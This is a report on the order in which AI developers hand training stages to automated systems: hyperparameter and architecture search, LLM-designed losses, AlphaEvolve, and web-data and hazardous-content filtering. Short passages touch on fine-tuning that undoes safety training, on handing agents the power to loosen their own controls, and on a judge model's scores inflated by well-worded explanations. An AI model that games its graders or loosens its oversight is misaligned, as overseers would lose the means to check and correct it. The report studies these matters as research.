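# The Order in Which Stages of AI Training Are Handed Over to AI Models

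## The stages of training a model and what handing one over means

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Building a model involves gathering text, choosing the network's structure and settings, writing the training code, judging the model's answers, looking for ways to make it misbehave, testing it and deciding whether to release it to the public. The whole sequence is the training pipeline, and each kind of work in it is a stage.

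According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people drove every step for most of the field's history, but the company, which develops the Claude models, now delegates a growing share of the work to AI. Developers have been passing more of the pipeline to automated systems since about 2012, long before Claude, first to search algorithms and later to AI models. In this report, a handover occurs when people pass all or part of a stage to an automated system.

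### From web text to release

Suppose a company wants to build a chat assistant. It starts with billions of web pages collected by crawlers, which are programs that follow links and save what they find. Much of this is spam, menus, error messages and repeated copies of the same press release. During data filtering, the company removes duplicates, drops pages it judges useless or harmful, and decides how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to keep. Many developers also add synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten.

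Pretraining comes next. The training program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that might follow. The program then computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that does follow. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, since it may well follow a question with five more questions.

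Fine-tuning adapts the base model to its job. The arithmetic can stay the same, but the data is a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically conversations in which the assistant replies well.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a prompt instead of copying an example. Something scores the answers, and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more probable and the others less so. Formally, training increases the expected reward E[r(x, y)], where x is the prompt, y is an answer drawn from the model and r is the score. Many recipes subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting point, because training on the score alone tends to produce bad answers that score well. The score can come from a person or from a verifier, a program that checks an answer mechanically, as a unit test checks code. It can also come from a language model applying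 written criteria, or from a reward model, which developers train on people's comparisons of answers to score new answers.

Before release, the company red-teams and evaluates the assistant. Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make the model misbehave, such as a phrasing that gets it to explain how to make a weapon. An evaluation is a test used to judge what the model can do or how it behaves. Someone then uses the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

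In real projects, the stages overlap and repeat. Teams use red-teamers' findings in further fine-tuning, and they evaluate partly trained models while pretraining is still running. Some work also spans several stages. Researchers choose the architecture (the structure of the network) and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights) before a run begins, then choose again for the next phase. Every stage also relies on research code and small experiments.

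### Tasks instead of phases

Because of that untidiness, the most detailed list of this work is not organised by pipeline stage. The research group Epoch AI published it in June 2026 in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which is named after a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by the tasks they involve. The O\*NET entry closest to an AI researcher opens with analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch's three authors drew up more than sixty narrower tasks.

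They considered sorting these by pretraining, post-training (everything done to the weights afterwards) and inference, which means running the finished model. Two problems put them off. A task such as writing code for experiments would appear under several headings, and other tasks would fit under none, because training in practice has many more phases than the two-part split suggests. They did not call the arrangement unworkable, only worse than the alternative they chose, which follows the cycle of research. It has six categories, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) glosses as follows:

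- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployments and other people's work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

Within "run", for example, one subcategory covers monitoring training as it happens, catching problems and recovering the run. Another covers keeping large computing clusters working. The taxonomy splits a task if its parts might plausibly be automated at very different times. It divides judgements of research taste especially finely, such as whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to make them.

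*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) uses an older, coarser division between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and allocate computing power, and research engineers, who write code, fix bugs and build datasets. The distinction already mattered to forecasts two years earlier. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed researchers who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

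A history is still better organised by stage, because researchers have mostly automated one stage at a time and published the results that way. But Epoch's categories apply within every stage. Data filtering, for example, includes deciding what counts as a good page, designing the filter, building it, running it over the crawl and analysing what it removed. A developer who has "automated data filtering" may have automated only the running of the filter.

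### Degrees of handover

Developers also hand over a single task gradually. An engineer can use AI to filter data by asking a chatbot for one line of code or by asking an agent for a finished filtering system. Toner and colleagues don't sharply separate AI that helps a researcher from AI that replaces one, because real workflows mix the two. Epoch instead grades the mix on a scale from 0 to 5. The pipeline examples below are illustrations that don't come from Epoch.

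| Level | What AI does | Example from the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Adds nothing | A committee reads test results and votes on a release without any AI help |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing; the work itself does not change | A researcher planning a crawl asks a chatbot which kinds of site to include |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A red-teamer writes an attack, has a model rephrase it twenty ways and reads each version |
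| 3, collaborates | Large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | A model writes the parts of a filtering program to an engineer's specifications, and the engineer assembles them |
| 4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | An agent, asked for a new evaluation, writes the questions, runs them and drafts the results for approval |
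| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | A model scores millions of answers during reinforcement learning, and the scores go straight into training |

Others have adopted the scale, usually abbreviating the levels to AL0 through AL5, and Anthropic now uses it to report shares of its internal work. The scale is still rough. The authors call their ratings subjective, and Epoch AI presents the post as their view and not necessarily the organisation's. The last row of the table also shows how much a rating depends on how the task is defined. Scoring a single answer is at level 5, but supplying the whole reward signal, which includes writing the criteria and checking whether the scores are any good, may be at level 3.

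Averages can mislead for the same reason. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, though both kinds of work would count as engineering. A success rate also doesn't measure how much of the work was automated. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

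### Execution, review and decision

Epoch's levels use one number for both how much of the work AI does and how closely a person watches. Moving from level 2 to level 4 changes both. This is harmless for many purposes, but it obscures the case in which AI does nearly all the work and people still check nearly all of it.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three things that a company can delegate: execution, review and decision-making. Execution is doing the work, such as writing research code, generating and filtering pretraining data, or supplying the reward in reinforcement learning. Review is checking that work for quality and for signs of harmful behaviour by the agents that did it. Decision-making consists of setting direction, by choosing which questions to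 investigate and which experiments to run, and authorising steps whose consequences would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as an expensive pretraining run, a release, or a loosening of the controls on the agents themselves. The paper points out that Epoch's task list includes choosing the next experiment but not deciding to relax the monitoring of agents.

People can hand over the execution of a stage without handing over its review, as happened with research code. By November 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, so people had handed over most of the execution. But the technology news site The Decoder had reported that human code review was the company's new bottleneck, so people must still have been doing a good deal of the review. On a scale with one number per task, research code would be a 3 or a 4, depending on how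 much weight review gets relative to writing. Separate ratings would show that AI had taken over most of the execution but not most of the review.

Conversely, people can keep a decision but no longer do the work behind it. A release committee might rely on evaluations that a model wrote, ran and summarised. Pistillo and colleagues call a handover complete only when AI systems have both the ability and the authority to execute, review and decide without people.

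### What receives the work

"Automated" covers very different methods, and data filtering has used most of them over time. The simplest is a fixed algorithm, whose rules people wrote out in full. For example, a filter might drop any page that has fewer than fifty words or duplicates another page. An engineer can read the rules and work out why the filter dropped a given page. Hyperparameter search often works this way too, with a program that tries settings according to a set procedure and keeps the best.

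A small trained classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort items into classes. People choose the examples, and training finds the rule for sorting. The rule is usually hard to read, but the classifier takes little enough compute to run over billions of pages, and engineers can estimate its error rate by testing it on pages they have labelled themselves.

With a large language model, the developer describes the criterion in words and can change it by rewriting the instruction, whereas a classifier would need new labels. Toner and colleagues describe how language models are used as judges at massive scale to filter training data, train for safety and grade solutions to problems. A language model costs much more per item than a classifier, so a developer may have a large model label a sample and then train a small classifier on those labels. The classifier then sorts the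 data by the language model's standard.

The last kind of recipient is an agent, a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a computing cluster. While the other systems take one item and return one result, an agent receives a goal and chooses the intermediate steps. It might inspect the crawl, write a filter, train a small model on the filtered data, and revise the filter if that model scores poorly. A reviewer has to check these choices as well as the final output.

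Epoch's scale measures only what AI contributes, so it does not capture these differences. A stage that an ordinary script runs from start to finish can be at level 0 even though no person does the work. This was common in the early history of automated training.

### Three dates for one handover

The handover of data filtering therefore has three separate dates. The earliest is usually when researchers first show that an automated system can do the work, often on a small model. Next is the first documented use in a major model, which a developer typically discloses in a technical report. Companies describe their methods selectively, so the practice began by this date at the latest and may have begun years earlier. The remaining date is when people stop checking each item.

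The end of item-by-item checking is the hardest point to establish. Companies seldom announce it, and it tends to arrive gradually, as reviewers go from reading everything to reading a sample and then to reading only what an automated monitor flags. The time it takes also varies widely between stages. A filter over a web crawl runs without item-by-item checks from its first day of use, because no team could read a billion web pages. For code the change can take years, because programmers already reviewed each other's changes before models wrote any, and they kept doing so afterward. Two stages can therefore come in one order by first demonstration and in the opposite order by the end of item-by-item checking.

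## Hyperparameter and architecture search

Researchers began automating the choice of hyperparameters and architectures years before language models could help. Around 2012, most still tuned by hand. They trained a network, looked at the result, changed a setting and tried again, often while also using a script to work through a fixed grid of values. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) noted that research on automatic alternatives went back decades. They suggested that researchers kept tuning by hand because it needs no extra software and gives them a feel for how the settings affect the result.

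In automated tuning, a person defines the range of hyperparameters to search, such as learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 32 to 512. A program uses a rule to pick settings from that range, trains a model with them, and measures the model's error on validation data, which are examples held back from training. It repeats this until the computing budget runs out, looking for the settings with the lowest validation error. No known formula gives that error, so the program has to train a model to test each combination of settings.

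### Random search

A grid search tries every combination of a few values per setting, so five values for each of six settings means 15,625 runs. Bergstra and Bengio proposed drawing every setting at random instead, which usually works better because only a few settings matter much on most data sets. Suppose there are two settings, only the learning rate matters, and the budget allows nine runs. A three-by-three grid tries three learning rates three times each, while nine random draws try nine different learning rates. A researcher who knew in advance which settings mattered could design a better grid, but those settings vary between data sets.

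Bergstra and Bengio repeated an earlier study's experiments on neural networks and found that random search produced models as good as or better than those from grid search, in a small fraction of the computing time. They also tried random search on deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network with 32 settings, which experts had tuned using a mixture of judgement and grid search. Random search statistically matched the experts on four of seven data sets, beat them on one and did worse on two.

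That is a respectable result for a method that doesn't use the results of its previous trials. It also suggests that people were quite good at tuning hyperparameters. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011) explains that humans had traditionally done this because they can be very efficient when only a few trials are possible. But computer clusters and graphics processors (GPUs) were making many more trials possible.

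### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization learns from earlier trials by keeping a statistical model of Ψ and updating it after every run. For any untried setting, the model gives a predicted error μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) used a form of Gaussian process that assumes similar settings give similar errors. The uncertainty is therefore small near settings already tried and larger further away.

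An acquisition function turns these predictions into a choice. Snoek and colleagues mainly used expected improvement, the average amount by which a new trial would beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

EI = σ [γ Φ(γ) + φ(γ)], where γ = (best − μ) / σ

Here Φ(γ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below γ, and φ(γ) is the height of the bell curve at γ. Suppose the best error so far is 20%, and there are two candidates for the next run:

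| Candidate | Predicted error μ | Uncertainty σ | γ | Chance of beating 20% | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the current best | 19.5% | 0.5 | 1.00 | 84% | 0.54 points |
| In an unexplored region | 21% | 3.0 | −0.33 | 37% | 0.76 points |

The rule picks the unexplored setting because it could turn out much better than 20%, though it will probably turn out worse. If the run gives 22%, the uncertainty in that region shrinks, the expected improvement there falls to almost zero, and the program tries the safer candidate next.

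Snoek and colleagues tested Bayesian optimization on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. An expert had carefully tuned a three-layer network to 18% error, matching the best published result. Bayesian optimization over nine of the network's settings reduced the error to 14.98%, with a learning rate about a hundred times smaller than the expert's. In another experiment, on Wikipedia articles, an exhaustive grid search over 288 combinations of settings needed 60 to 120 processor-days, while Bayesian optimization found better settings in a fraction of the trials.

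People still chose the network, the nine settings and the score.

### Neural architecture search

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) handed the design of the network itself to a model. Evolutionary algorithms had been changing the structure of networks for more than a decade, but Zoph and Le considered them too slow or too reliant on hand-made heuristics to be practical at a large scale. Their controller, a small recurrent network, generates an architecture as a sequence of choices. For each layer, it picks the height, width and number of filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the image. With four options for each, a layer has 64 possible forms and a stack of fifteen layers has about 10²⁷, before counting the possible connections between layers.

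The controller learns by reinforcement learning, with an architecture in place of an answer. The program builds the proposed "child" network, trains it for 50 passes through the data, and computes a reward R from its validation accuracy. It then changes the controller's weights θ in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇θ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) (Rₖ − b)

where m is the number of child networks in the batch, aₜ is the t-th choice in the description of child k, and b is a running average based on earlier results. If recent children have averaged 0.70 and a new one earns 0.75, the update makes each choice that went into the new one slightly more probable.

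Each reward required training a network. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 architectures on CIFAR-10, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) puts the duration at two weeks, or roughly 11,200 GPU-days. The best network had an error of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best earlier network of a similar type, and ran 1.05 times as fast. The researchers still finished with an ordinary grid search over the learning rate and a few other settings. The gain was larger in language modelling, where a component found by search cut perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on a standard benchmark by 3.6, to 62.4.

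Later methods reduced the computation required by a factor of ten to a thousand. Many used weight sharing, in which all candidates use a single set of trained weights, so the program can score a candidate without training it from scratch. The proposal rules also became more elaborate, and Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested whether the added complexity helped. Random search with early stopping, which abandons weak candidates partway through training, reached 2.85% error on CIFAR-10, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading method with a trained controller. On the language benchmark, it reached a perplexity of 56.4 against 56.3 for ENAS. DARTS, a stronger method, did better than both. But random search with weight sharing then set a record for architecture search on the language benchmark and performed comparably to DARTS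 on images.

If random draws from a space do nearly as well as a trained controller, much of the quality probably comes from the space, which people had designed. Gaps in published papers also made it hard to credit any particular method. Li and Talwalkar reviewed 12 recent papers from leading conferences and could not exactly reproduce any of them, because each lacked some of the necessary code, random seeds or tuning details. Most of the papers reported only the best architecture found, apparently from a single search.

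### What reached large language models

Google researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, by hand in 2017. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) still described it as the architecture of most modern neural networks. Automated architecture search has had some minor influence. In 2024, for example, Nvidia used it to remove or replace parts of a finished transformer, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B, producing a 51-billion-parameter version that was cheaper to run.

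The main obstacle is the cost of each trial. If one pretraining run cost $50 million, a search with as many trials as Zoph and Le's would cost $640 billion. Developers can search with small models instead, but the best design at 20 million parameters may not be the best at 200 billion.

Researchers have relied on scaling rules to predict how large models will perform. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to how the loss falls as parameters, data and computing power increase, and extend the curve to the size they want. They use it to estimate roughly how large a model to train, how much text to train it on, and what loss to expect. The large run is then close to a single trial with a mostly predicted outcome, so an algorithm that proposes new settings has little opportunity to learn from failures. People choose which designs to test in the small runs.

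### Language models that write the proposals

A conventional search can return only configurations within the search space its designers defined. If that space covers only filter sizes and layer counts, the search cannot produce a new kind of layer. A language model can avoid this limit by writing its proposal as a program.

*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) applied this to preference optimization, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The training loss is a function f(βρ), where ρ measures how far the model has shifted from its starting point towards the preferred answer, and β is a fixed constant. The standard choice, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses log(1 + e^(−βρ)), and researchers had invented several alternatives by hand.

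Lu and colleagues showed GPT-4 some of these losses with their scores and asked it to write a new one in Python. A unit test rejected broken code. Their program then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with the new loss, scored the model's answers on a conversation benchmark, gave GPT-4 the result, and asked for another loss. After about 100 trials, they selected a loss they named DiscoPOP. It is close to the DPO loss when the model favours the wrong answer, and shifts towards an exponential loss as the model comes to favour the right one.

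On a second benchmark, not used in the search, DiscoPOP raised the win rate against GPT-4's answers from DPO's 11.23% to 13.21%. Each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the difference could be due to chance. The loss that scored highest during the search did slightly worse than DPO on the second benchmark, at 10.68%, which suggests that the search had partly overfitted to the benchmark it used. GPT-4 wrote the losses and graded both benchmarks. People supplied everything else, including the data, the base model, the hyperparameters and the list of inputs a loss could use.

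*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) still takes the older approach of searching over functions with adjustable parameters. It runs the search on simulated control tasks, then transfers the result to language models. Lu and colleagues did not limit their search to such functions, and they fine-tuned a language model in every trial. Sakana AI, the Japanese company behind part of the DiscoPOP work, later reported that its ShinkaEvolve system had written a new loss for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. The loss helps spread tokens evenly among the subnetworks.

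### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's version of the loop for whole codebases. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores programs. Two Gemini models propose edits: a fast one generates many ideas, and a stronger one occasionally contributes better ones. The system runs each edited program, stores it with its score, and includes some of the stored programs in later prompts.

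Google applied AlphaEvolve to a kernel, a low-level program that carries out one operation on a chip, in this case a matrix multiplication used to train Gemini. The kernel splits large matrices into tiles, and its speed depends on their size. Engineers had written rules for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules by timing candidates on real chips, using half of the matrix shapes that engineers had encountered in practice and keeping the other half for testing. According to the white paper by Novikov and colleagues, the new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the training time. The work took days. Such a job usually takes several months according to the white paper, but weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

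This kernel optimization was a documented use in a major model, Gemini. It succeeded where architecture search had mostly failed because each trial took little compute, since timing a kernel doesn't require training the model. The change also didn't alter the mathematics of the operation, so a bad proposal could waste time but not make the model worse. For a riskier edit to the code for attention, the transformer's core operation, the system compared every proposal with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

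Novikov and colleagues describe the kernel work as Gemini optimising its own training process. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts a gain as recursive only if it strengthens the system's capacity to produce further gains, so repeated optimisation is not enough. Finishing a training run 1% sooner saves a good deal of money at Google's scale, but it doesn't make the next Gemini better at writing kernels.

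Li and Talwalkar's finding has also recurred. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares purpose-built code-evolution systems with two plain methods. One asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model some earlier programs that ran and then asks for a new batch. In every setting, at least one of the plain methods matched or beat the purpose-built system on an equal budget. Novikov and colleagues, however, had found that their own system did worse on two mathematical problems when they removed the evolutionary part. Evolution may therefore help on some problems, but a reported gain doesn't show that evolution produced it.

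### Architecture search with language models

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) returns to the problem that Zoph and Le started with, this time using language models. Its system, ASI-Arch, designs linear attention layers. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work, but linear attention only doubles it. One component proposes a design and writes the code, another trains the model and fixes bugs, and a third writes up the results for the next round. The system can also look up notes on about 100 research papers.

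It ran 1,773 experiments on models of 20 million parameters. Xu and colleagues then retrained about 150 promising designs at 340 million parameters, counted 105 of them as state of the art, and took five up to 1.3 billion. The best of the five beat DeltaNet, the hand-designed baseline, by an average of 0.97 points across 14 accuracy tests. Mamba2, a strong human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points.

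The best design gained 1.52 points on the eight accuracy tests used in the search, but only 0.25 on the six new ones. A later hand-designed variant of DeltaNet scored 0.58 points below the original in the same comparison, so differences of half a point may not mean much. The five designs also processed training text 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed at least 40% more memory. The models had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model has.

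A language model's opinion of each design, on qualities such as elegance and novelty, makes up a third of the search score. Its influence grows late in the search as the other two parts level off. Xu and colleagues intended this, to keep the search from optimizing only for benchmark results. The forum post *asi arch does this hold up* objects that a well-worded explanation might raise the model's rating without improving the design.

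Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of each component in the designs. It attributed 51.7% to the human papers, 38.2% to the system's earlier experiments and 10.1% to new ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the share attributed to new ideas was 6.6%. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) argues that language models in general favour a narrow set of familiar patterns and struggle to write complex architectures that run. In a later test of ASI-Arch with a different language model, only 37.4% of attempts produced a usable result. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* proposes cutting existing code into reusable modules and having a conventional algorithm rearrange them, while the language model fills in the remaining choices.

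*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) uses a language model to design the search space and an ordinary search method, which can be as simple as random search, to explore it. The model proposes architectures, and the system trains them briefly and ranks them. The system then breaks a strong one into slots with several alternatives for each, and the search method tries combinations of these. In older methods humans designed the space, and Li and Talwalkar's results had suggested that much of those methods' performance came from that design.

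### Why the search came back

The first demonstrations of automated search came well before 2012 for both hyperparameters and architectures, while Nvidia's cut-down Llama and Google's faster Gemini kernel date from 2024 and 2025. The delay arose because running thousands of trials was feasible only with small models. Trust had little to do with it, since nobody had ever inspected all of Zoph and Le's 12,800 networks, and people looked closely only at the winner.

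Language models make better use of a small number of trials. An agent can read an error message or notice that a run was unstable and make a specific change in response, much as researchers did when they tuned by hand. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent inspects the earlier results, makes one change, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the validation score improves. A full search takes about 100 runs and a little over eight hours. One version of the agent can change the architecture and another can change only the hyperparameters, so the researchers can measure what the architectural changes add. Other agents now edit whole training recipes in the same way.

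Even after cheap trials, it still takes a large training run to find out whether a design works at full size, and someone has to decide that the design is worth the money.

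## Data filtering

A web crawl is far too large for people to check page by page. The February 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 3 billion pages. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) removed duplicated paragraphs and still had 706 million pages in English, averaging about 750 tokens each. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them all once would take about 13,000 people a year of full-time work.

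Engineers therefore began by writing rules for what counts as a good page, and by 2024 they were having language models apply written criteria.

### Rules, Wikipedia and Reddit

The filter for Google's C4 dataset, from 2019, kept only lines that end in punctuation. It dropped any page containing the dummy text "lorem ipsum", a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or a word from a list of bad words. The effects of such rules are hard to predict. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that the punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of the text. They also tried removing duplicates across 96 snapshots, starting with the newest. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text that remained was worse than the 90% that was deleted, and contained more advertisements and lists of keywords.

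Simple rules also miss pages that are grammatical but worthless. Wenzek and colleagues at Facebook therefore measured how closely each page resembled Wikipedia. For each of 48 languages, they trained a small statistical model on Wikipedia to predict a token from the four before it. They then computed each page's perplexity under that model, which is low when the page reads like Wikipedia, and used it to split each language's pages into equal thirds. Word representations trained on the most Wikipedia-like third of the English pages scored 77.9% on a test of analogies, against 62.0% for the least Wikipedia-like third. But the bottom third also included chatty blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums. The researchers thought some of this could be useful, so they published the perplexity scores without deleting anything.

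*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3. A classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1 based on its words. Its good examples were Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least a few upvotes, and its bad examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages. OpenAI kept each page with probability (2 − s)⁻⁹. A page scoring 1 always stayed, a page scoring 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and a page scoring 0 had a 0.2% chance, so a few pages unlike the good examples still got in. *The Pile* (2021) describes a similar filter for another dataset, which would have kept about 6% of the crawl with OpenAI's setting.

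Wikipedia's editors, publishers and Reddit's voters had already supplied the examples, so nobody at OpenAI had to define a good page. Their choices were not neutral. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the filter and ran it on American school newspapers. Papers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas tended to get higher scores.

The method still works well. In a comparison of filters for *DataComp-LM* (2024), a classifier about as simple as OpenAI's outperformed both perplexity filtering and a classifier built on a neural network's representation of each page.

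### A rubric, a large model and a small classifier

To filter web pages for Llama 3, Meta's team described its quality requirements to Llama 2 and asked whether each page in a set met them. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the team then trained classifiers on Llama 2's answers and used DistilRoberta, a small, fast model, to score every document. It built separate classifiers the same way to find pages with code and mathematical reasoning. This was one of the first documented uses of a language model's judgments to filter a major model's training data.

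Meta kept its data private. Penedo and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face published a full version of the recipe with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages drawn from their FineWeb dataset.

Llama 3 70B first scored 460,000 random pages from one snapshot for educational value, using a rubric that awards up to five points, one at a time. The rubric includes an instruction to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that the model doesn't favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of scientific papers.

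The next step was to train a cheap imitation of Llama's scoring. An existing small model turned each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers fitted a linear formula to 410,000 of Llama's scores:

predicted score = w · e + b

The classifier computes a page's score from its embedding, using weights and a constant learned in training. The team tested it on 50,000 pages held out from training. They then ran it on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours, and kept the pages whose score rounded to 3 or more.

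If FineWeb's pages are about as long as those in *CCNet*, the numbers work out roughly as follows:

| Step | Who or what does it | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rubric | People | None |
| Score a sample | Llama 3 70B | 460,000 |
| Score the whole dataset | Small classifier | 20 billion |
| Keep scores of 3 or more | Fixed threshold | 1.7 billion |

The large model read about one page in 43,000. Reading every page would have been very expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026), which sorts the FineWeb-Edu subset by school grade, estimates that labelling that subset alone with Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, would cost about $46 million.

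The classifier doesn't imitate Llama exactly. Its F1 score on the test pages was 82%. F1 combines the share of the classifier's picks that Llama would also have picked with the share of Llama's picks that the classifier found. If both shares are 82%, Llama would have rejected about 300 million of the pages in FineWeb-Edu. The test measures agreement with Llama, not with people, because it uses Llama's scores as the correct answers.

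Even so, the filter helped a lot. Penedo and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects where guessing gives 25%. It also raised accuracy from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Both are exams, so they favour a filter that selects school-like pages. The threshold of 3 was a compromise between results on tests like these and on others such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene.

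Experiments with small models have largely replaced reading pages. The FineWeb team trained more than 70 such models over the whole project, using about 80,000 GPU hours, thirteen times as many as running the educational classifier took. People looked at samples, compared the benchmark scores and chose the thresholds.

Other developers have used a longer chain of models to apply the rubric to the corpus. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish filter that began with a large model's scores for about 6,000 pages. A very fast classifier trained directly on those scores was right only 54% of the time. A mid-sized model learned the scores better but could process only about 97 pages a second. The developers therefore had the mid-sized model make some 480,000 keep-or-discard decisions and trained the fast classifier on those. The fast classifier then agreed with the mid-sized model on 94.4% of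 new pages and ran about 90 times faster.

### Removing hazardous material

Developers also filter data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Training a finished model to withhold that knowledge is a weak defence if anyone can download the weights, because a few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually undo it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never read the material would be harder to misuse.

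*Deep Ignorance* used Llama 3.3 70B to extract key terms from 24,453 biology papers for a blocklist. About 92% of training documents passed this check because they contained too few of the terms. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then review the rest and keep those it judged harmless. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Llama's work was finished before the main filtering run began. According to a summary by EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the project, no large language model took part in the run itself.

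The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, did much worse on biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, but no worse on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. They could still use dangerous information if it was put in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this, but none of the defences tested held up against fine-tuning combined with dangerous information in the prompt.

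Anthropic reported a smaller effect in the same month. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and training new models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering cut the accuracy above chance by a third. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly, while the results for mathematics were noisy.

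Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for choosing a classifier, so they tested classifiers on documents written by models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written criteria, did best with an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they used the small model. They also tried having Sonnet check what the small model flagged, but the model trained on the resulting data had slightly more hazardous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents, which would mean the test ranked the classifiers wrongly for real data.

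Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model needed about 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered one to reach the same level of medical ability. The effect grew with model size.

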